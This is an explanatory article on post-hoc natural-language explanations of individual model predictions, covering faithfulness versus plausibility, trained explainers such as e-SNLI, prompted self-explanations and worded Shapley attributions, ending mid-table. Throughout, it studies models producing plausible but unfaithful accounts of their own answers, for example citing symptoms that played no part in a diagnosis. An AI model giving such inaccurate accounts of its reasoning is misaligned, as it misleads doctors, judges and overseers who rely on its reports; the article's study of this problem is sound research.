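# Post-hoc natural-language explanations of individual model predictions

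## What a post-hoc explanation in natural language is

A post-hoc explanation in natural language is text in ordinary words that gives reasons for a machine-learning model's answer after the model has produced it. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to decide or advise on individual cases. Many of the models are neural networks, which compute an answer from an input through long chains of arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers. A person can look at all of these numbers and still not know why a particular loan application failed. Research on this problem is called explainable AI or interpretability. It has also produced heat maps, charts and lists of similar past cases, but most people now encounter explanations as text because chatbots will explain any answer when asked.

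In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built short patient profiles from a public heart-disease dataset and asked language models whether each patient had the disease. One profile describes a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that doctors do not class as angina, a flat ST segment (a part of the heart's electrical trace), and normal cholesterol, blood pressure and fasting blood sugar. A model might answer "heart disease" and then write: "The flat ST segment suggests that the heart muscle is not getting enough blood. Together with the chest pain, this makes heart disease likely."

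The two sentences cover one prediction about one man. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, calls an explanation local when it applies to a single input or its close neighbourhood. A global explanation describes how the model reasons across all its data. The difference matters in a case retold in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others, because asthmatics in its training data had received more aggressive treatment. A global explanation of that model should include the asthma rule. Someone reading local explanations, patient by patient, might read many before one mentioned asthma.

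"Post-hoc" has two senses in this literature, and they can classify the same explanation differently. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation post-hoc if it comes from a method applied after training to a model that was designed without regard to explanation. The paper contrasts this with models such as decision trees, whose structure is itself the explanation. It puts chatbots in neither class, because a chatbot learns to produce both answers and explanations. Lyu and colleagues instead call an explanation post-hoc if it is produced after the model's prediction.

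For text, timing is the more useful criterion, because a text written after the prediction is final cannot have influenced it. The two sentences about the patient are post-hoc by this criterion. They are also a self-explanation, since the same model wrote the answer and the reasons. The explainer is whatever writes the text, whether that is the same model, a second model or a template.

### Free text and highlighted words

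The main alternative to free text is to highlight parts of the input. The most common kind of highlight is a feature attribution, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes as a list of numbers a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each aᵢ estimates how much token i mattered to the answer. For the heart patient, the tokens in "flat ST segment" might get high scores and those in "normal cholesterol" scores near zero.

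Unlike a list of numbers, free text can include facts from outside the input, such as what a flat ST segment suggests, and describe how parts of the input combine. Lyu and colleagues discuss the sentence "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". A model that classifies reviews will probably still predict "negative" if only one of "mediocre" and "bad" is masked. A method that scores words by deleting them one at a time would therefore assign no importance to either word, while a written explanation could state that either word is enough.

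This freedom makes free text harder to check. If a highlight is right, deleting the highlighted words should change the answer, and anyone who can run the model can test this. A free-text explanation is not part of the input, as Sun points out, so there is nothing to delete. Nothing requires the text to match the input either, so it can cite a symptom the patient never had.

### Three orders of generation

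An explanation could have influenced an answer only if it came before the answer. Sun, following a grouping by Lyu and colleagues, gives formulas for three arrangements, where x is the input, y is the answer and z is the explanation.

Predict then explain: p(y | x), followed by p(z | x, y).

The first step gives the probability of each possible answer given the profile, and the second gives the probability of each possible explanation given the profile and the answer. The answer "heart disease" is an input to the explanation, but someone could rewrite or delete the explanation's two sentences without changing the answer. This order makes the explanation post-hoc. The two steps can use different models.

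Explain then predict: p(z | x), followed by p(y | x, z).

A model can generate the explanation z first, with probability p(z | x) given the profile x, and then the answer y, with probability p(y | x, z) given both. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, has this form. Researchers study it separately from post-hoc explanation because the text can influence the answer. However, the model may still derive the answer from the profile alone, in which case p(y | x, z) = p(y | x).

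Lyu and colleagues therefore reserve the name "explain then predict" for a stricter design, p(y | z), in which the component that produces the answer receives only the explanation, not the profile. The answer must then be based on the explanation, but it could be based on a superficial feature, such as the explanation's length.

Both jointly: p(z, y | x).

In words: the probability of each pair of explanation and answer, given the profile. One model learns to produce the two together. By the chain rule of probability, the joint formula splits either way:

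p(z, y | x) = p(y | x) · p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

So the formula doesn't specify whether the answer or the explanation comes first. But a language model writes one token at a time, so one must come before the other in any output. If the answer comes first, the explanation is post-hoc, however the model learned to write it. The order matters when interpreting experiments. Mayne and colleagues, for instance, randomize it, so their results pool post-hoc explanations with explanations written before the answer.

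### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its answer. Earlier papers had often conflated the two.

The heart patient example shows how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a researcher reruns the model on altered profiles, or counterfactual inputs. If the researcher lowers the age band to 30–40 and changes nothing else, the answer changes to "no heart disease". If the researcher restores the age and changes both the ST segment and the chest pain to healthy values, the answer stays "heart disease". The model's two sentences are then unfaithful because they cite the ST segment and chest pain, which made no difference, and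 omit age, which did. A cardiologist might still find them convincing, and the medicine in them might even be correct. But Madsen and colleagues stress that a self-explanation has to be about the model's own logic, so being true about the world is not enough.

A different explanation of the same model's answer could be: "The patient is between 40 and 50. That alone produced the answer, and the chest pain and the ST segment played no part." No doctor would accept this as a diagnosis, but it is faithful to the model and would be far more useful to a hospital deciding whether to keep it.

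Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. One could also ask doctors which findings they themselves rely on and present their reply as the model's reasons, which would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues add that when an explanation looks wrong, a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model reasons strangely and the text reports it correctly, or the model reasons sensibly and the text misreports it.

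An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. Lipton finds the same pattern in people, noting that reporters and social scientists have shown that college admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

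Faithfulness is a matter of degree, though. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's computation, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation does not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful. They would rather know on which tasks, or on which kinds of input within a task, a method is faithful enough to use. For example, a method might be faithful enough on film reviews but not on question answering.

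### Why faithfulness has no answer key

Researchers can ask people whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanation of a network's answer for an explainer to imitate. Explainers have instead mostly been trained on the justifications people write for answers, as in e-SNLI, a dataset of human-written explanations. Madsen and colleagues expect this training to produce text that becomes very convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

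An engineer can record every number a neural network computes on the heart patient's profile, but researchers have no agreed way of translating those millions of numbers into a reason like "because of his age". Every test of faithfulness therefore has to use a substitute for that translation.

The substitutes rest on assumptions that can fail. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models with identical answers reason the same way. Lyu and colleagues give sorting algorithms as a counterexample, since they all return the same sorted list but use different steps. Other tests depend on a model reasoning similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar answers, but an image classifier could recognise one cat by its body shape and a nearly identical cat by its ears. Tests that delete words one at a time rely on the words contributing independently, and the review of the mediocre film is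 a counterexample.

An explanation can help users without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached any answer.

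Researchers now mainly use three kinds of test to judge whether a free-text explanation is faithful. They change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change, check whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, or compare the text with measurements from inside the network. One would expect a faithful explanation to do well on all three, but the tests may not measure the same property. Sun reports that, in experiments on chains of thought, training a model to do better on one faithfulness test did not consistently improve its scores on others.

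One partial way around the problem is to plant the reason in the data. In a procedure described by Lyu and colleagues, researchers randomly reassign the "positive" and "negative" labels on a set of film reviews, so that nothing in the reviews predicts the labels any more. They then change every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. A model that learns to predict these labels better than chance must be using the articles, so an explanation that credits the word "wonderful" is wrong. This is the closest the field gets to an answer key, but it works only for artificial setups, and an explainer that passes the test may still fail on a model whose reasons nobody planted.

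### Expert systems and the four sources of explanations

Researchers began separating a system's reasoning from its explanation before today's neural networks. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections, used hand-written if-then rules. Users could ask it WHY it needed a piece of information or HOW it had reached a conclusion, and it would show them the relevant rules in English (Lacave and Díez, 2004, *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*). According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, physicians ranked explaining decisions first among 15 desired abilities of such systems, and never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth. But MYCIN could not give the medical justification for a rule, and long chains of rules made poor arguments. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) objected that such traces suit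 the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. It proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, in which an explainer could reorganise the reasoning and add further knowledge of the subject. In the paper's prototype, REX, the expert system passed on filtered clues about its reasoning, one module used its own domain knowledge to build a justification around them, and another put the result into English. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the "line of reasoning" from the "line of explanation" and compares the method to how human experts fill gaps from textbook knowledge when they cannot recall every step. The explanations became easier to follow, but they could include arguments that had played no part in reaching the answer.

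REX could start from a readable line of reasoning. A neural network leaves none, so a modern explainer needs another source of material, and researchers have tried several. The simplest is to ask the model itself. Madsen and colleagues grant that this has an advantage, since the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, and the model could in principle draw on everything that went into the answer. A second model can also write the explanation from the profile and the answer, much as an outside doctor would. Or a program can compute importance scores for the parts of the profile and put them into words, such as "the patient's age contributed most". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares such worded scores with the reasons that models give for their own answers, and examines how much each helps to predict the model's response to an altered input.

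The remaining source is the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer and position while it processes the profile. An explainer that translates these into text works from the computation itself, but its explanations may still be unfaithful. Lipton describes an early system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to turn the first one's internal state into a verbal account of its strategy. The second model learned its wording from explanations that human players had given, and Lipton warns that its accounts might not describe the first model's decisions, however plausible they sounded.

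## Models that write explanations, learned from human examples or prompted

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers usually got neural networks to justify their answers in sentences by training a text generator on human-written sentences. Prompting has since replaced most of this work, because a chatbot will explain an answer on request. But researchers had to state the older systems' training objectives exactly, which makes it easier to see what a fluent explanation does and doesn't depend on.

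### Training a generator on human reasons

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) uses the simplest version of this approach. It builds on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs of English sentences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck".

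The researchers first collected explanations from online workers, who saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote why the label was right. For the truck example, a worker wrote that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Many workers used uninformative formulas such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", so the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten. They still found an error rate of just under 10% in a random sample of 1,000 explanations.

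Then they trained a network on the result. It turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, from which a classifier predicts the label and a generator writes an explanation one word at a time. During training, the generator also receives the correct label, as a word placed in front of the explanation. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the standard one for text generators:

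L_explanation = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, x, y)

Here x is the input, y is the label and wₜ is the t-th word of the worker's explanation. If the generator gives the worker's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gives the word a probability of 0.01, the word adds 4.6. The network learns to classify at the same time, so the full loss is a weighted sum:

L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

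Camburu and colleagues set α to 0.6 because that value gave the best label accuracy on held-out data.

Finally, they applied the generator to the model's own predictions. New pairs come without a correct label, so the generator explains whichever label the classifier predicted, right or wrong, which makes the explanation post-hoc.

The explanation loss is lower when an explanation resembles what a person would say, and it has no term for how the classifier reached its label. Suppose the classifier relied on the heart patient's age, but cardiologists had written about the ST segment. The faithful explanation "because of his age" would then have a higher loss than a sentence about the ST segment. The training data also contain no explanations of the model's mistakes, because people explained only correct labels.

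In one of those mistakes, the first sentence described three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, and the second described people in hoods posing for a picture. SNLI labels this pair as entailment, but the model answered "neutral" and wrote that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean posing for a picture. Camburu and colleagues concluded from this explanation that the network had overlooked the words "facing the camera". It may have, but a generator trained on thousands of workers' "just because" sentences for neutral pairs might have written much the same explanation whatever the classifier had overlooked.

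Adding the generator barely changed label accuracy (83.96%, against 84.01% without it), but the explanations were poor. The model labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, and the researchers judged about 35% of the explanations for those 80 to be correct, meaning that the text gave a valid argument for the label. They got better explanations by having one network write the explanation first and another then predict the label from that explanation alone. In the best version of this design, 64% of the explanations were correct, and label accuracy was about two points lower.

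Camburu and colleagues also hoped that explanations would expose models that rely on shortcuts. A model can often guess an SNLI label from the second sentence alone, because some words occur mostly with one label ("sleeping" occurs mostly in contradictions). They trained networks on only the second sentence. On 100 test pairs, these networks predicted 66 labels correctly but produced only about 7 correct explanations. This suggests that valid explanations are harder to produce by shortcut than correct labels. But a model that writes a valid explanation may still have used a shortcut to choose the label, since the generator has access to both sentences and could produce a valid explanation for a label that was guessed correctly.

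The results on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied English, suggest that labelling a pair correctly and explaining the label are separate abilities. Without further training, the classifier got 57% of the labels right, compared with about a third for guessing. The researchers judged only about 2% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs to be correct. Most of the text was nonsense or off topic, so the generator was not describing what the classifier used to choose its labels.

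### Birds, a video game and cars

The approach started with images. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built what they believed was the first deep network to justify visual classifications in natural language. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how the model works ("This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"), from "justification" explanations, which point to visible evidence that fits the answer, such as the bird's red eyes. Their network generated justifications, which they thought were more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

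Their data were 11,788 photos of 200 North American bird species, with five sentences per photo. The people who wrote the sentences had described the birds and had not been explaining anything. This caused a problem, because a good description can be a bad explanation: "a large bird with a white neck and black back" fits a western grebe but also a Laysan albatross. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for sentences that identify the species. Their network minimises

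L_R − λ · E[R_D(w̃)], with R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

L_R is the same word-by-word loss as in e-SNLI, with the photo and the species as input. w̃ stands for a sentence sampled from the generator, E for the average over such sentences, C for the correct species and λ for the weight of the reward. The reward R_D is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the correct species when given only the sentence. A sentence that mentions the grebe's red eye should earn a higher reward than one that mentions only its white neck.

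Sampling words involves discrete choices, so ordinary training cannot work out how a small change in the network's weights would change the reward. The researchers used a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

∇E[R_D(w̃)] = E[R_D(w̃) · ∇log p(w̃)]

In practice, this means sampling a sentence, scoring it, and making it more probable in proportion to its score.

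Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system wrote for 91 photos. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78 on a scale of 1 to 5, but it was only slightly ahead of two others. A version given only the species name, which therefore wrote the same sentence for every photo of a species, came second with 2.92, and a version trained only to describe photos averaged 3.11.

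The reward makes the text informative about the species but does nothing to make it informative about the classifier. The sample explanations opened with a fixed formula, such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because", and the network wrote only the rest. When Hendricks and colleagues deliberately gave the generator a photo of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, the explanation included colours that the swallow did not have. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) addresses this kind of error by extracting phrases such as "bird is black" from an explanation and using another model to check whether each matches the image. This can catch invented colours, but a real feature of the bird would pass even if the classifier did not use it.

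In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) defined the term as explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and stated that the explanation need not reflect how the system actually decided. They tested this on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of actions and explanations. From these the researchers wrote a grammar that could generate many similar sentences, and they trained a translation network to turn the game state and the action into such a sentence. Depending on the map, the network produced a sentence of the right type for 69% to 80% of test cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common type.

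In a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players and trained on these directly. They compared two generators. One took as input only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is all a learning program needs to play well. The other took the whole board and tended to produce longer sentences about plans and upcoming dangers. When asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board generator and 15 chose the other. Most people therefore preferred explanations that could cite things the agent did not need in order to play well. The study could not measure whether the explanations were faithful to a program's decisions, because human players made the moves in the videos.

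Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to connect the text to the decision. Their controller was a network that predicted a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. It used attention, which multiplies each region of the image by a weight before passing it on. A second network then wrote a description and a reason, such as "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway".

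Kim and colleagues compared three ways of connecting the two networks, all of which gave the text generator the controller's outputs. In the strongly aligned version, the generator received the image as weighted by the controller's own attention. In the weakly aligned version, the generator had its own attention map, αʲ, but paid a penalty for departing from the controller's map, αᶜ:

D_KL(αᶜ ‖ αʲ) = Σᵢ αᵢᶜ (log αᵢᶜ − log αᵢʲ)

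The sum is over the image regions and is zero when the maps are identical. The last version had its own attention map and no penalty, so it could justify the car's behaviour with anything in view. Kim and colleagues called its outputs "rationalizations" and those of the two aligned versions "introspective explanations".

In one clip, the controller attended to a slow vehicle ahead. The aligned generators wrote "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unaligned one wrote that the car was turning right. Across 250 clips, human judges rated 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations as correct, compared with 64.0% of the unaligned ones (rationalizations), a difference of five clips. They rated 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations as correct.

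These ratings could not show which version was most faithful, because the judges assessed whether a reason fitted the video. The training explanations also came from people watching video. Online workers viewed 77 hours of human driving and explained it as if they were driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this made their data post-hoc rationalizations by observers, and add that nobody can obtain human explanations of what the controller was "thinking". Attention is also an imperfect guide to how the controller produced its output, because a region with a high weight need not affect that output. Still, the alignment penalty is the only term in any of these losses that compares the explainer with the model it explains.

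### The same reasons before and after the answer

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to multiple-choice questions, such as whether a hiker would put food in a recycling center, a house or a backpack. Workers saw each question with the correct answer marked and explained why that answer was the most appropriate. The first version of the resulting dataset, CoS-E, had 7,610 training questions. Rajani and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT, a 2018 language model, by continuing its training on these examples.

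They trained one version to explain before an answer was available and one to explain afterwards. The first version's input was the question and the choices, followed by "commonsense says". The second version's input also included the answer and ended with "because". The two versions' explanations were often identical or differed only slightly in wording. For the hiker, the first wrote that a backpack is a place to store food and supplies, and the second that a backpack is used to carry food and supplies. People who saw only an explanation, without the question, guessed the answer 42% of the time with either version. They guessed it 52% of the time with explanations written by humans, which shows how noisy the training data were.

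A reader therefore could not tell from the text whether the model had already seen the answer. Only explanations written without seeing the answer could help choose it. When the researchers passed these explanations to a separate answering model, its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. The benefit disappeared on a harder version of the test with five choices per question, where the model scored 55.7% with explanations and 56.7% without.

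### Searching for contradictions

In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) proposes looking for unfaithful explanations by checking whether a model's explanations contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) automated this check for a model trained on e-SNLI.

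Their search works backwards from the contradiction. They first train a second network to reverse the explainer, so that it takes the first sentence of a pair and an explanation and produces a second sentence that might have led to that explanation. Then they take an explanation the model has written and construct statements that conflict with it, either by deleting "not" or by moving the content into a template for a different label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep". The reversing network generates an input for each conflicting statement, and the researchers run the original model on that input. They count a contradiction only if the model writes one of the conflicting statements word for word.

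In one case, the first sentence was about a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

From 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. The researchers inspected 100 of the distinct pairs and judged the generated inputs realistic in 82, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the test set. The true number is probably higher, because the search did not count contradictions worded slightly differently. But three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed, so a user might not run into one for a long time.

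Camburu and colleagues note that when a model gives two contradictory explanations, either at least one of them is unfaithful or the model reasoned badly on at least one of the inputs. The texts alone don't show which. For example, a model asked whether an image contains an animal might detect a dog, then fail to detect the same dog when asked about a husky. Its explanations, "there is a dog" and "there is no dog", would contradict each other, but both would be faithful.

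The tested version of the model writes its explanation first and predicts the label from that explanation alone, so its explanations are not post-hoc. A false claim that snowboarding happens indoors would directly affect the label. In a model that explains its prediction afterwards, the same contradiction could appear in the text while both labels stayed correct. The 4.5% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for post-hoc explanations, although the search method can still be used on them.

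### From training to prompting

Rajani and colleagues ended their input with the word "because", which was already a kind of prompt, since the model continued the text from there. GPT needed fine-tuning to do this well, and without it, its explanations shared far less wording with the human ones. Later language models were trained on much more text and then trained to follow instructions, so they can write a sensible explanation without a dataset made for the purpose. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses the same written instructions to elicit explanations from three models by three developers.

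Prompted language models still learn from human examples. They are first trained to predict the next word of text that people wrote, with essentially the same loss as the e-SNLI generator, and that text includes many people giving reasons for things. Their explanations resemble human reasons as a by-product of this general training, whereas Camburu and colleagues trained for that resemblance on purpose.

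The post-hoc prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* is for questions about a passage of text. Adapted to the heart patient, it would read roughly as follows:

> Use only the patient profile. Predict whether the patient has heart disease, then explain why that answer follows from the profile. Reply with two fields and nothing else: "answer", then "explanation" in one to three sentences.

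When the model starts writing the explanation, its context (the text it can use) contains these instructions, the profile and the answer it has just written. This is the p(z | x, y) arrangement from the previous section, with the instructions as part of x.

The prompt's question, why the answer follows from the profile, is about medicine, and a doctor who had never seen the model could answer it. The workers who wrote CoS-E answered the same kind of question. The question "Which parts of the profile led you to this answer?" is at least about the model, although a model may respond to both questions in the same way.

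Some of the original explanations provide little information. For example, when asked what kinds of literature Social Darwinism and theories of race were, the model answered "pseudo-sciences" and explained that the passage mentions them as "pseudo-sciences". This explanation is true and justifies the answer, but adds almost nothing to it.

### Choices in the prompt

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses a similar prompt for its chain-of-thought condition but puts a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, and this change in order alone means that the text is no longer post-hoc. If the prompt doesn't fix the format, the model may give some of its reasons before the answer and some after it, and a researcher then has to sort the outputs before interpreting them. A fixed format also makes explanations easier to compare by program, but a limit of one to three sentences may make the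 model leave out a reason that mattered.

Rules about content can do more damage. The original prompt requires the explanation to use only information from the passage, which helps keep explanations relevant but can rule out accurate ones. Suppose the model had learned in training that Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1805, and would have given his name without the passage. An accurate explanation would then break the rule, and to follow it the model would have to attribute its answer to a sentence it hadn't needed.

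A researcher also has to decide when to ask for the explanation. If a single prompt requests an answer followed by an explanation, the explanation cannot influence the answer, but the request for it might, perhaps by making an easily defended answer more likely. Asking for the explanation in a follow-up message avoids this, because the model has already answered.

The alternative is to paste the profile and the answer into a new conversation and ask for the reasons there. If the new conversation repeats the text of the old one exactly, the model computes the same activations again, apart from tiny rounding differences, and no information is lost. Usually, though, the new prompt attributes the answer to "a model" or "a doctor". The explainer then has the same weights as the model that answered, but it did not arrive at the answer in this conversation, and it is in much the same position as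 an outsider. If the model wrote a chain of thought before answering and the application removed it, the explainer also has to work without it.

### Why an accurate report is possible but not guaranteed

A model that explains its own answer in the same conversation still has the weights and the profile that produced the answer. Most current language models are also transformers, which can use their activations at earlier words when computing later ones. When such a model writes "The flat ST segment suggests", it can use numbers it computed while choosing "heart disease", which a second doctor or a different model would not have.

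However, the model has only limited access to its earlier computation. Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier words. If the decision about the patient formed in the last few layers, only those layers can use it when the model writes its explanation, and little computation remains to put it into words.

Chance can also be part of the reason for a model's answer. A model might give "heart disease" a probability of 60% and "no heart disease" 40%, and many applications pick an answer at random according to these probabilities. In about four runs out of ten, the explanation would have to start from "no heart disease". A fully accurate explanation would mention that the case was close and that the answer could have been different. People rarely write such things about their own conclusions, so a model has few examples to imitate.

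The main obstacle is that imitating a doctor is easier for the model than reporting its own decision. It can read the profile and the answer and write what a doctor would say about such a patient, without using any trace of that decision. Ordinary training on human text teaches this skill, and no step of it checks an explanation against the computation behind the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether models nonetheless have and use privileged access, meaning information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. If the model relied on the ST segment, it could write the same two sentences by consulting its decision or by imitating a doctor. If it relied on age, only consulting its decision would lead it to mention age, and researchers who test self-explanations by altering the input look for cases of this kind.

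## Putting feature attributions into words

A two-stage approach scores the input features with an attribution method, then uses a template or a language model to turn the scores into sentences. Because it doesn't ask the model for its reasons, it also works for models that cannot write, such as the collections of decision trees that researchers often use on tables of patient or customer data.

### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

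The best-known scores are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The fraction is a weight, which makes φᵢ the average change over all the orders in which the features could join.

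Suppose a model scores the heart patient's risk from two features, with these invented numbers:

| What the model knows | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 |
| Chest pain only | 0.50 |
| Age only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Adding chest pain first raises the score by 0.20, and adding it after age raises the score by 0.30, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Age raises the score by 0.10 or 0.20, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the full difference between 0.30 and 0.70. Shapley values always add up in this way.

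This sentence follows from the numbers:

> Starting from a score of 0.30, the chest pain added 0.25 and the patient's age added 0.15.

This one does not, although it looks like simple subtraction:

> Without the chest pain, the score would have been 0.45.

The table shows that the score would have been 0.40. The two features add 0.10 more together than they do separately, and the Shapley values split that extra amount between them.

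SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or estimating these values in machine-learning models. An exact calculation needs an output for every possible set of features, and 21 features form about two million sets. SHAP therefore uses shortcuts for decision trees and sampling for most other models. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) applied a sampling version to language models that scored loan applications, and still needed about 440 model runs per application. They also asked four small models to state each feature's likely effect in general, not its effect on a single prediction. The answers matched the direction of the SHAP scores for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model, while guessing would match a third.

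LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple model, usually linear, to the complex model's outputs on altered versions of the input, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients serve as the attribution scores. A linear fit to the four invented scores gives 0.25 and 0.15 again if all four are weighted equally, but about 0.27 and 0.17 if the full profile has a weight of 4, each profile with one feature has 2, and the empty one has 1. Two reasonable methods can therefore produce different numbers for the same prediction, and any sentence written from those numbers depends on the choice of method.

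### When the scores are wrong

A worded attribution can be unfaithful because the scores misdescribe the model or because the text misdescribes the scores. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured these two problems separately. The study's model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It uses demographics, cognitive tests and four more expensive kinds of data: MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid measurements and genotype.

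Kamalov hid every combination of the four costly kinds of data in the complete records of 307 people, and compared five ways of handling the gaps, such as filling in the average patient's values. A scan that nobody performed contains no information about the patient, so a faithful attribution should give it a score of zero. Kamalov calls any attribution to missing data "phantom attribution". On average it made up 12% to 23% of the total attribution, depending on how the model handled the gaps, and 28% to 45% when all four kinds were missing.

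These scores are arguably correct, because the model did use the filled-in values, but a doctor who reads that the PET scan lowered the patient's risk will assume that there was a scan. The size of the problem also depends on an arbitrary setting, the choice of what stands in for a feature treated as unknown when Shapley values are calculated. When Kamalov filled the gaps with averages and used the average patient as the stand-in, the phantom share was exactly zero. With a sample of real patients as the stand-in, the share was 17.8% for the same model.

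The error carried over into the reports that language models wrote from these scores. The more credit the missing data had received, the more often the reports cited it as evidence.

### From templates to narratives

The simplest way to put the scores into words is with a template such as "The feature that contributed most was ___". A correctly coded template reports the scores accurately but produces stiff lists. An intermediate approach was to train a dedicated explainer. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained one, *MaNtLE*, on thousands of synthetic classification tasks, and its explanations were on average at least 11% more faithful than those of LIME and a related method, Anchors. However, it describes groups of predictions rather than single ones.

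Most recent systems use a general language model to turn the table of scores into a narrative. XAIstories, by Martens and colleagues, did this with SHAP scores. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), both lay users and experts preferred the XAIstories narratives and found them easier to understand. Preference is weak evidence of quality because a narrative can make readers more confident without making them more accurate. Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues, adds a second language model to grade the first one's narratives.

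Van den Bulck and colleagues define a narrative by its cause-and-effect links between the features and the decision, and SHAP scores contain no such links. The table for the heart patient shows that chest pain added 0.25, but not that the model associates chest pain with poor blood supply, or that it represents blood supply at all. A narrator asked for a coherent story has to supply those links from its general knowledge.

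### Checking rank, sign and value

It is much easier to test whether a text matches its scores than whether the scores match the model, because the correct answers for the text are known. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use a check proposed in an earlier study. A language model extracts each feature's importance rank, sign of effect and value from the narrative, and ordinary code compares these with the original table.

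Suppose a narrator wrote about the heart patient: "His age, between 50 and 60, was the main reason for the high score, while his chest pain slightly lowered it." The check would give this result:

| Feature | In the table | In the text | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 1st, raises score, present | 2nd, lowers score, present | Rank, sign |
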